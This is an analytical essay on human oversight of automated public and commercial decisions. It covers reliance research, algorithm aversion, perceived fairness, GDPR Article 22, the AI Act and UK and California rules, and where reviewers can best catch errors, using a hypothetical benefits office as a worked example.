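*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, describes two rates that together measure appropriate reliance: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Here they are 98% and 30%. An office that recorded only how often its staff agreed with the machine would get 96.6%, which would not show that they miss most of its errors.

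*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets a demanding standard that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. A caseworker who accepts every recommendation fails this standard, however accurate the system is, because she is merely complying. Yet this office would make 500 errors instead of 540 if all its caseworkers did the same. Accepting every recommendation can therefore be a reasonable policy for an office that has tested the system, even if none of its staff could spot a bad one.

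The testing matters because trust can be correct by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a research tradition in which trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Two managers might both let the system check dates, one because she tests it every three months on old claims and the other because a sales demonstration was impressive. Both are right to rely on it today, but only the first manager's trust is warranted, because only hers would fall if an update doubled the error rate.

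The table records what caseworkers do, which may differ from what they think. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats trust as a state of mind and over-reliance as behaviour. A caseworker with a minute for each file may accept recommendations she doesn't trust, and persuading her to be more sceptical would not give her more time to check them.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

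Some philosophers think it is a mistake to trust AI at all. Annette Baier's 1986 distinction between trust and mere reliance supports them, because a machine has no commitments to break. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in a 2018 essay that no one should trust AI. She regards trust as a relationship between peers, and thinks people should instead hold the companies that build and run AI to account. On this view, an official who asks the public to trust "the algorithm" hides the people who chose it and profit from it.

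*Measuring and mitigating overreliance* defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things of another party. Researchers who study automation usually see no need for that party to feel bound by a promise, as long as the expectation is well founded. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen also thinks people can trust objects. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped asking whether it will hold, and Nguyen counts this unquestioning attitude as trust. His account is a fairly good description of the caseworker who no longer reads the notes, though it doesn't make her attitude wise.

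The choice between the words "trust" and "reliance" makes little difference to the caseworker, because both sides would want evidence that the system is reliable, but it matters more to the claimant. Suppose the system's error rate is only 1%, but the office never reopens a case. The claimant can reasonably expect a correct decision, but if his is wrong, nobody will answer to him for it. The critics are right that reliability doesn't provide this accountability. An office isn't a person, but it can make a commitment, explain itself and pay compensation, so it makes sense to speak of relying on the machine and trusting the office.

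### Why people reject algorithms and also prefer them

Experiments on whether people rely on machines seem to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with between 206 and 1,036 participants each. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used eight facts about each business student to forecast how well that student had done. Before the paid round, some practised on 15 students and saw how their forecasts turned out. Others saw how a statistical model's forecasts turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

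People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Seeing their own larger mistakes didn't make them less likely to choose their own forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. In one of the smaller studies, the drop in choosing the model among people who had seen it do better was not statistically significant, but it was when Dietvorst and colleagues repeated that study with more people.

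Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight) and let them revise their guesses. People moved 45% of the way towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people.

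Logg and colleagues then gave 403 people one of the forecasting tasks from *Algorithm Aversion*, without showing them anybody's past results. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Much of the conflict between the findings arises because the people who abandoned algorithms had usually watched them err, and were often comparing them with their own judgement, which people tend to overrate. Even in *Algorithm Aversion*, people who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or had no clear preference.

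Experience also affects how much people rely on algorithms. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 70 US national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 members of the public, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. A veteran caseworker who has seen the system misread documents may also rely on it less, although a heavy workload may make her accept its recommendations anyway.

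People don't seem to reject an algorithm just because they know it makes mistakes. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, told 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, that a model and a human forecaster were both wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average when predicting pupils' test scores. Participants who had to accept the forecast they chose still picked the model 66% of the time. They never saw how individual forecasts turned out, which may be why they didn't react as Dietvorst's participants had. If so, an office might lose less trust if it published its machine's error rate next to its staff's than if people heard only about the machine's worst mistakes.

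### What larger studies find about public acceptance

Two 2025 reviews pooled hundreds of results like these. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of the typical spread between individuals (d = −0.21). They think resistance depends strongly on context, is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it.

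MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarises the other review, which covers 163 studies and more than 80,000 people. The review finds that people tend to prefer AI only when they consider it more capable than a person and don't think the task requires attention to them as individuals. They may want AI to forecast a product's sales but a doctor to diagnose skin cancer, even if the AI is more accurate. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was, so the findings depend partly on the coders' impressions. If the review is right, claimants might accept a machine checking dates but object to it judging their excuses.

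These studies are mostly experiments, and their participants don't necessarily represent any country's population. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites Pew Research Center surveys in which most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions (2023) and US workers were more worried than hopeful about AI at work (2025). Despite these views, the share of US organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, according to surveys of personnel staff.

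A 2026 survey of 1,919 US job seekers by Wang and colleagues shows why willingness to use a system is a poor measure of trust in it. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply. Benefits claimants have even less choice, because they can't take their claims to a competing office.

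### Does it seem fairer when a person decides?

Researchers can test what human involvement adds by varying who decides while holding the outcome or the system's performance fixed. The results are mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Lavanchy and others in which applicants rated fully algorithmic hiring as less fair than hiring that involved a person. In a loan experiment by Yurrita and others, being able to contest the decision made it seem fairer, but *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes that the researchers found no effect of human oversight.

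*Artificial fairness?* reports an experiment on police decisions with more than 600 participants. Overall, they were as likely to consider a decision unbiased when an algorithm made it as when an officer did, though this varied between the two scenarios. The outcome affected their judgements more than who made the decision, and they rated the same kind of decision as less biased when it turned out well. Outcomes are a poor test of bias, since a prejudiced decision can turn out well by luck.

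Perceived fairness is worth measuring, but it doesn't show whether a decision is fair. *For Me or Against Me?* argues that bad news may seem fairer from AI than from a person, and that people would then be more willing to accept it without a challenge. If so, an office whose appeals fell after it automated couldn't tell whether its decisions had improved or people had only become less inclined to object. According to *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026), a system that passes formal fairness tests may still seem unfair, because people judge it by their own incomplete picture of how it works.

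Wang and colleagues varied performance as well as procedure, asking 1,919 job seekers to make eight choices each between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems differed at random in who decided, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a person, the option of a human evaluation from the start, and an independent bias audit. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that a job seeker would choose a system.

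| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a person decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal to a person | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
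| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Job seekers therefore valued a human decider about as much as sparing 20 in every 100 qualified applicants a wrongful rejection. But they had only a three-point preference for a person deciding on every application over a person deciding after an AI screen, and that preference didn't grow as wrongful rejections became more common. When AI screens first, nobody looks at the applications it rejects, so the person can't correct its wrongful rejections. On these figures, an employer could provide most of the reassurance of a human decider without having anyone review the applications AI rejects.

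### The charge of humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) apply the title term to this kind of reassurance, which uses phrases like "human in the loop" to make an AI system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. Greenwashing similarly makes a product look kinder to the environment than it is.

They object partly to the word "loop". In a remotely controlled robot, sensors send information to a controller and instructions flow back, so a person can be an actual part of the loop. A benefits decision usually has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop only means keeping her informed, usually without expecting her to do anything. The phrase can therefore describe a caseworker who controls a decision or one who only hears about it. Baum and Laux's definitions avoid some of this confusion because they specify what happens if the person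 does nothing.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has and what evidence shows it. If there is no evident effect, they think the claim is probably humanwashing. These are good questions to ask an office, but their paper is an argument and doesn't measure how common humanwashing is. Evidence may also be missing only because nobody has looked for an effect. And a reviewer can have a large effect without protecting anyone, like the caseworkers who fix 150 errors but add 190.

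Experiments suggest that human review can reassure the reviewers while doing little to stop the machine's errors. Sele and Chugunova let some participants adjust the forecasts they received. These participants chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often than those who couldn't make changes, and rated their confidence in their predictions at 48 out of 100, compared with 41. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to correct a recommendation with a large error than one with a small error. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which incorrect support from a supposed AI system swayed people judging criminal defendants.

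Human involvement in a decision can also protect people. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where workers used an algorithm to help decide which cases to investigate. Their decisions produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and income or status than workers had produced without the algorithm, and smaller than the researchers estimate the algorithm would have produced alone. A family would therefore have had some reason to feel reassured that a person had made the decision. That reassurance would have been misplaced in an office whose reviewers approved everything, and the family could not have known which kind of office it was dealing with just from being told that a person had decided.

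### Being heard

A defender of human involvement can accept all this and still say that involvement has purposes other than correcting errors. Psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people judge a process as fairer when they can state their case, even if they speak too late to change the decision. One explanation is that a hearing shows people that the authority recognises their standing. This explanation parallels the argument from dignity, but evidence that people value a hearing can't prove that anyone owes them one.

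Wang and colleagues tested whether applicants value procedure only for the errors it corrects. An appeal that reverses half of all wrongful rejections would save 5 in every 100 qualified applicants if the machine wrongly rejects 10% of them, and 15 if it wrongly rejects 30%. Applicants who cared only about correcting errors should therefore value the appeal much more in the second case. In the experiment, the value they placed on an appeal hardly changed with the error rate, and the difference was within a margin that the researchers had set in advance as too small to matter. The same was true of the human option and the bias audit.

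This is consistent with people valuing a hearing for its own sake, but doesn't prove it. Applicants may have doubted that an employer with such a bad system would run a good appeal, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than the stated figure. They were also choosing between imaginary employers, and the appeal took no time or effort.

The finding about hearings that come too late suggests that being heard can matter even when it changes nothing. It also means that an office could keep people satisfied with a hearing that it ignores, so their satisfaction is not evidence that the hearing works. Whether such a hearing is acceptable seems to depend on whether the office is honest about it. The office can tell a claimant that the decision is final but that an official would still like to hear what happened to him, and he can then decide whether that is worth his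 time. But if it tells him that a person considered his case when she only clicked "accept", it has deceived him, even if he feels better.

### What could warrant trust instead

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that people should aim to trust the trustworthy, not simply to trust more. To do that, claimants need evidence that would look different if the office deciding their claims were doing badly. A human signature isn't such evidence, because a careless office can supply one as easily as a careful one.

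Published error rates are better, provided the office publishes the right ones. A refused claimant needs the error rate among refusals. If 250 of the benefits office's 2,000 refusals are wrong, that rate is 12.5%, even if 95% of all the system's decisions are correct. He also needs to know what counts as an error and which version of the system the office tested. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, shows why both matter. It measured correctness by agreement with labels that people had assigned, which could themselves be wrong. The researchers also repeated some tests about five months later, when the model behind the same name might have changed, so they couldn't separate the effect of their settings from the effect of time.

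*Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what would trigger action. It notes that one public body may both justify and scrutinise the same assessment, which is a good reason to want an independent auditor. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, job seekers gave a bias audit less weight than any other feature, perhaps because it gives a rejected applicant nothing to use. But an audit can show that a system refuses one group too often, which nobody could discover from a single refusal. The features that most reassure people can therefore be quite different from those that give them most reason for trust. However, an auditor who only compares decisions with the rulebook would still approve the hospital refusal.

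The claimant can catch what that auditor misses if the office gives him reasons he can check. If the letter states the deadline and the date his form arrived, he can dispute either date, and he knows how long a delay his hospital stay would have to excuse.

A person subject to an automated decision also needs an appeal that can change the result, and the office that made the decision can publish how its appeals turn out. If 400 people appeal and 120 win, appeals can succeed, but the 30% success rate is harder to interpret. A low rate could mean that the first decisions were good or that the appeals officers weren't listening. An outside official could help tell which by deciding a sample of the failed appeals afresh.

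Few claimants will read any of this, but their trust can still be warranted if a newspaper, a charity or an auditor watches the figures and would raise the alarm if they got worse. Their trust would then depend, indirectly, on how well the office actually treats claimants.

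## What does the law require of the human in the loop?

In many places, the law requires offices to involve people in automated decisions. Some laws restrict decisions made without any human involvement, while others require that someone be able to supervise the machine. A reviewer who accepts a recommendation every thirty seconds could satisfy the first type of law but leave her office in breach of the second.

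### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use information about people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such effects include losing a benefit and, in the regulation's own example, having an online credit application automatically refused.

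There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information such as health records. A fully automated benefits system that used the hospital patient's medical notes would therefore need either his explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

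If "solely" is read literally, an office can avoid all this by having a caseworker click once. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention", a phrase that leaves open how much intervention is enough.

European data protection authorities set a stricter standard in guidelines revised in 2018, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023 when it found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in blocking drivers the company suspected of fraud.

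### When a score counts as the decision

The leading case on Article 22 is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her, it disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

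If the lender's refusal had been the only step that counted as a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to give her one, because it would not have made a decision, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court avoided this gap by interpreting "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Article 22 therefore applies to a credit agency when a lender "draws strongly" on its score. The court added that the article is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

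Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the judgment to mean that Article 22 can apply even if bank staff took part, provided they nearly always followed the score. That is a fair account of the result, but the court reached it by treating the earlier scoring step as the decision. It didn't rule on whether the bank's staff had done enough, so the judgment doesn't establish what a reviewer has to do. The case also concerned a score that one company sold to another. An office that runs its own system can explain its recommendations, so the gap in OQ's case might not arise there, but the court's worry about organisations circumventing Article 22 would still apply.

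How often staff follow a machine is also a poor measure of how strongly they draw on it. In the invented benefits office, the machine is right 95% of the time, so caseworkers who caught every error and made none would accept 95% of its recommendations. The office's caseworkers accept 96.6%, and either rate could be described as "almost all cases". A regulator who wanted to tell careful reviewers from careless ones would have to look at how they reached their decisions.

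### The right to an explanation

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too weak. According to the judgment, available on BAILII, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her had suggested that her credit was very good. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the formula, the value the firm gave her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

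The Court of Justice chose a different standard in February 2025, under which people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

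A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

They reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The hospital patient might learn that the office would have paid him if his form had arrived by 10 March, but not whether the office ever accepts late forms because of illness.

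This right to an explanation mainly protects people whose decisions fall under Article 22. If a reviewer really considers every claim, the decisions are no longer solely automated, and claimants may lose the right. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly fills this gap by giving people a separate right to an explanation of the role certain high-risk AI systems played in a significant decision, even if a person made the decision.

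### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would have listed the situations in which organisations may fully automate decisions. It would also have allowed them to use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. At present, a customer can argue that automating a loan decision isn't "necessary" if the bank has staff who could make it, and the proposal would have removed that argument.

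The Commission presented the change as a clarification. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, also thought the Commission was abandoning a general ban.

National governments seem to have been unconvinced. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the changes to Article 22 had apparently disappeared from an early compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in its *Digital rulebook* (2026). A summary of that position in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, includes changes on pseudonymised data, excessive requests and breach reporting, but none to Article 22.

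The Council can't change the GDPR by itself. It will start negotiating with the European Parliament once MEPs have agreed their position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 and both judgments therefore still stand in late 2026, though the negotiators could revive the Commission's idea.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

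The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 requires the provider (the organisation that develops the system or has it developed) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially any that remain after the Act's other safeguards.

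The provider must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What overseers must be able to do | An example in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | They know it often misreads handwritten dates, and can see when refusals suddenly rise |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training and on-screen reminders warn them about accepting recommendations by habit |
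| Interpret its output correctly | They know that "80% likely to qualify" doesn't mean the claimant meets 80% of the conditions |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | They can pay the hospital patient although the system recommends refusal |
| Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | They can hold back all refusals after a faulty update |

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, nobody may act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Governments can waive this rule for police and border work if they consider it disproportionate.

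Article 14 mostly covers design, so a provider can comply with it and then sell the system to an office that gives its staff no time to use the controls. Article 26 therefore puts duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The benefits office would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell claimants that the system was being used on them. These duties fall on organisations, so the Act doesn't make the caseworker personally liable for missing an error.

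The requirement on automation bias is fairly weak. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act focuses on how providers make people aware of the bias and doesn't adequately address its causes in design and working conditions. A caseworker trained to recognise the bias may still have no time to open the file.

None of these duties applies yet to the benefits office. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU separated the AI part of the Omnibus from the rest so that it could extend the deadlines in time (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert), and the change was adopted on 29 June (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring,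 and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act as first passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to deal with systems they were already using.

### Taking part and being able to oversee

Baum and Laux think the two EU laws require different things of people. As worded, Article 22 depends on whether a person was present in the decision, while Article 14 depends on whether a person could oversee the system effectively.

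A European benefits office has to comply with both Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act, and good oversight under one doesn't exempt it from the other. Suppose a caseworker in one office signs every decision after a thirty-second look. Another office automates its decisions but holds each refusal overnight, while a trained supervisor examines suspicious ones and can stop the whole batch. The first office does better on a literal reading of Article 22, because a person took part in every decision. The second has probably done more to satisfy Article 14, but most of its refusals are solely automated, so it also needs a law that authorises them and provides safeguards.

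The contrast is less sharp in practice, because the 2018 guidelines and the Amsterdam court already require more than a human's presence. A presence rule is also easier to check. An inspector can look for a signature in seconds, but it is much harder to establish whether someone could have overseen a system effectively. Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough", and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

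### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. The UK government's online copy of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's formal title, marks the original article as superseded.

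Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

This definition is harder to meet by having someone simply sign off the machine's decision, but failing the test now has milder consequences. An organisation may make most significant decisions by machine alone if it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits, closer to the old Article 22, remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. A British lender could therefore automate many refusals for which an EU lender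 would need a specific exception, while a disability benefits office would gain much less freedom.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has been revising its guidance to fit the Act. Its earlier guidance on AI said that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available information and any additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. The guidance also says that organisations should analyse how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject recommendations.

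### California's two approaches

California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete test of the three. Its rules on automated decision technology cover larger businesses that use personal information to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. They apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can show that it has kept a person involved only if that person:

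- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output;
- reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Businesses that were already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to notify people beforehand, explain on request how they used the technology and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

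An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially assisted a human decision-maker, but the regulator dropped this after businesses objected. A company can therefore avoid the rules by employing a competent reviewer. A person then reviews its customers' cases, but the customers lose the notice and the opt-out and may never learn that software recommended a refusal. This is reasonable if the reviewer corrects many errors, but the rules don't require the company to check whether she does.

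In September 2026 California also adopted a law against dismissing workers by AI alone, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on automated management. The privacy rules mostly give people information and choices, whereas this law bans one kind of fully automated decision. Its effect will depend heavily on how courts and regulators interpret "alone". If a manager's signature is enough, an employer could comply by having a manager approve a list of dismissals without reading the files.

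### Green's critique

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found three approaches. Some policies restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion to override the machine, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green thinks all three approaches assume, against the evidence, that people can do the job the policies give them. The experiments on human review support much of this, since reviewers often miss the machine's errors and add their own. A ban on solely automated decisions also doesn't cover the many systems that only advise an official. Giving officials discretion doesn't ensure that they use it well, and nobody has shown that the usual elements of "meaningful" involvement, such as explanations and training,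 reliably fix the problem.

His other objection is that these policies make flawed systems easier to adopt. If an agency can answer every criticism by pointing to the person in charge, it has less reason to ask whether it should use the system at all. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score whose workings its maker kept secret, partly because the judges remained free to disagree with it.

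Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it. In the benefits office, managers would have to test their caseworkers' review first, and would discover that it adds more errors than it removes.

Defenders of oversight can accept most of Green's evidence and still argue that it counts mainly against badly designed oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control when people have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They define oversight by its results. It must make harm less likely or less severe, and an organisation must deliberately assign it to trained people.

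*Keeping an Eye on AI* also proposes spreading oversight over several layers, so that no single reviewer has to catch everything. In the benefits office, a caseworker might correct individual claims, an analyst might look for patterns over weeks and change the system, and a compliance officer might check that the office is following the law. This is a useful response to Green, because much of his evidence concerns individuals checking individual decisions. But the paper offers a framework and a list of open problems, and it doesn't test whether offices that adopt the layers do less harm.

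The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data and achieve suitable accuracy, as well as allow for oversight. A provider therefore can't lawfully defend a badly inaccurate system by pointing to its override button. This also weakens the charge that human oversight legitimises flawed systems, at least on paper, although regulators have yet to enforce these duties. People may also want a human decision for reasons unrelated to catching errors. Green's demand for evidence would still apply whenever an office claims that its reviewers make decisions more accurate.

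### A claim every thirty seconds

Suppose a caseworker accepts a machine's recommendation every 30 seconds. She gets through her 1,430 monthly claims in about 12 hours, while checking them properly would take about 238. She has the authority to override the machine and knows how it works, but she rarely opens the supporting notes. The table applies each test to her as if her office were in the place that test covers. California's privacy rules don't cover public agencies, so for that test she works for a lender instead.

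| Test | Likely result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | A person took part | The article doesn't apply |
| Article 22 with the 2018 guidelines | Her part is a token gesture | The office needs an exception, most likely a law with safeguards |
| SCHUFA | The recommendation may itself be the decision if refusals nearly always follow it | The same |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | She lacks the support to oversee effectively | The office breaks its duties, even if the provider has met its own |
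| UK "meaningful involvement" | Probably not meaningful | The office must offer safeguards, and faces tighter limits if it uses health data |
| California's privacy rules | She doesn't analyse the other relevant information | The lender owes notice, information and an opt-out or appeal |

Except under the AI Act, failing a test doesn't by itself make a decision unlawful. The office must then treat the decision as automated and meet whatever duties follow. An office that did this from the start could spend the 12 hours on the claims of people who object.

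None of these laws sets a minimum time for review, and for good reason. Thirty seconds may be enough to compare a date stamp with a deadline, but it is far too short for a disability claim with twenty pages of medical evidence. An average can also mislead. A caseworker who spent ten minutes on each of 4 claims and six seconds on each of the other 96 would average about thirty seconds a claim, but her involvement might be meaningful only in those 4.

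A claimant can't know which kind of review he received, but under the GDPR the organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complied. So the office would need records for each claim, such as which documents the caseworker opened and why she accepted the machine's output. If the log for the hospital claim showed that nobody had opened the doctor's note, the office would struggle to argue that a person had considered the case, even if the file had been on the caseworker's screen for a long time.

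## Where in an automated system should people sit?

Laws on automated decisions leave offices a lot of freedom over how to use their staff. A caseworker who spends 12 hours a month accepting a claim every 30 seconds could instead use that time to read 72 claims for ten minutes each, hear two dozen appeals or help rewrite the deadline rule. Each choice would catch different mistakes, and few offices can do all three.

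### Automating one function at a time

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer acts by itself and ignores the person. Petroleum engineers use a similar scale with eight levels.

Parasuraman and colleagues later proposed choosing a level of automation separately for each of their four functions. A benefits office, for example, could automate nearly all the gathering of facts but let the machine only suggest a decision. They advised designers to ask how each choice would affect people's workload, awareness and skill, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious its mistakes would be. Where mistakes are dangerous, they were more cautious about automating the choice of action than the gathering of information.

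These scales describe one operator working with one machine. They have no level for the official who hears an appeal or the minister who writes the rule, though either may prevent more harm than the caseworker using the system.

### What each position catches

| Position | What it catches | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every case | Errors a reader can see in the file | Staff time that rises with every case | Many errors, once approval becomes routine |
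| Taking deferred cases | Errors the machine is unsure about | Longer reviews of fewer cases | Confident errors |
| Acting as second reader | Errors that only one reader makes | A full extra reading, plus settling disagreements | Errors both readers make |
| Monitoring live | Sudden faults | Trained staff on duty, with power to stop the system | Single errors that look normal |
| Auditing samples | Error rates and patterns | A fairly fixed number of hours | Most individual errors |
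| Hearing appeals | Errors that the affected person can spot | Time that rises with complaints | People who don't appeal, and errors in their favour |
| Setting aims and limits | Bad rules, before they hurt anyone | A little time from senior people, repeated as results come in | Cases nobody foresaw |
| Deciding whether to automate | Systems that nobody should use | A trial, and some delay | Problems that appear only in use |

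Live monitoring is most useful when things go wrong fast. In August 2012, faulty software cost the US trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. In the benefits office, a supervisor might see refusals jump from 20% to 35% after an update and hold the letters. She wouldn't notice the hospital refusal, because one more refusal barely changes the figures on her screen.

A second reader, unlike an approver, decides each case without seeing the machine's answer. Suppose she is wrong about 10% of claims and the machine about 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, then in 10,000 claims they are both wrong on 50 and disagree on 1,400. A third official who settles 90% of the disagreements correctly leaves 140 errors, for a total of 190, compared with 500 for the machine alone. But if her errors include half of the machine's 500, the total rises to 350. At ten minutes a claim,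 the second reading also takes about 1,670 hours a month.

### Passing the uncertain claims to people

In the simplest version of deferral, the machine gives each recommendation a confidence score, and the office sends a reviewer every claim whose score is below a cut-off.

Suppose the office has 1,000 hours a month for review. It could spend six minutes on each of the 10,000 claims, or an hour on each of the 1,000 with the machine's lowest confidence scores. With an hour per claim, reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the claims they review and wrongly override 2% of the correct recommendations. The result of the second option depends on how many of the month's 500 errors are in those 1,000 claims.

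| | They contain 300 errors | They contain 50 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 9,000 claims the machine decides | 200 | 450 |
| Errors the reviewers miss | 90 | 15 |
| Correct recommendations they wrongly override | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 304 | 484 |

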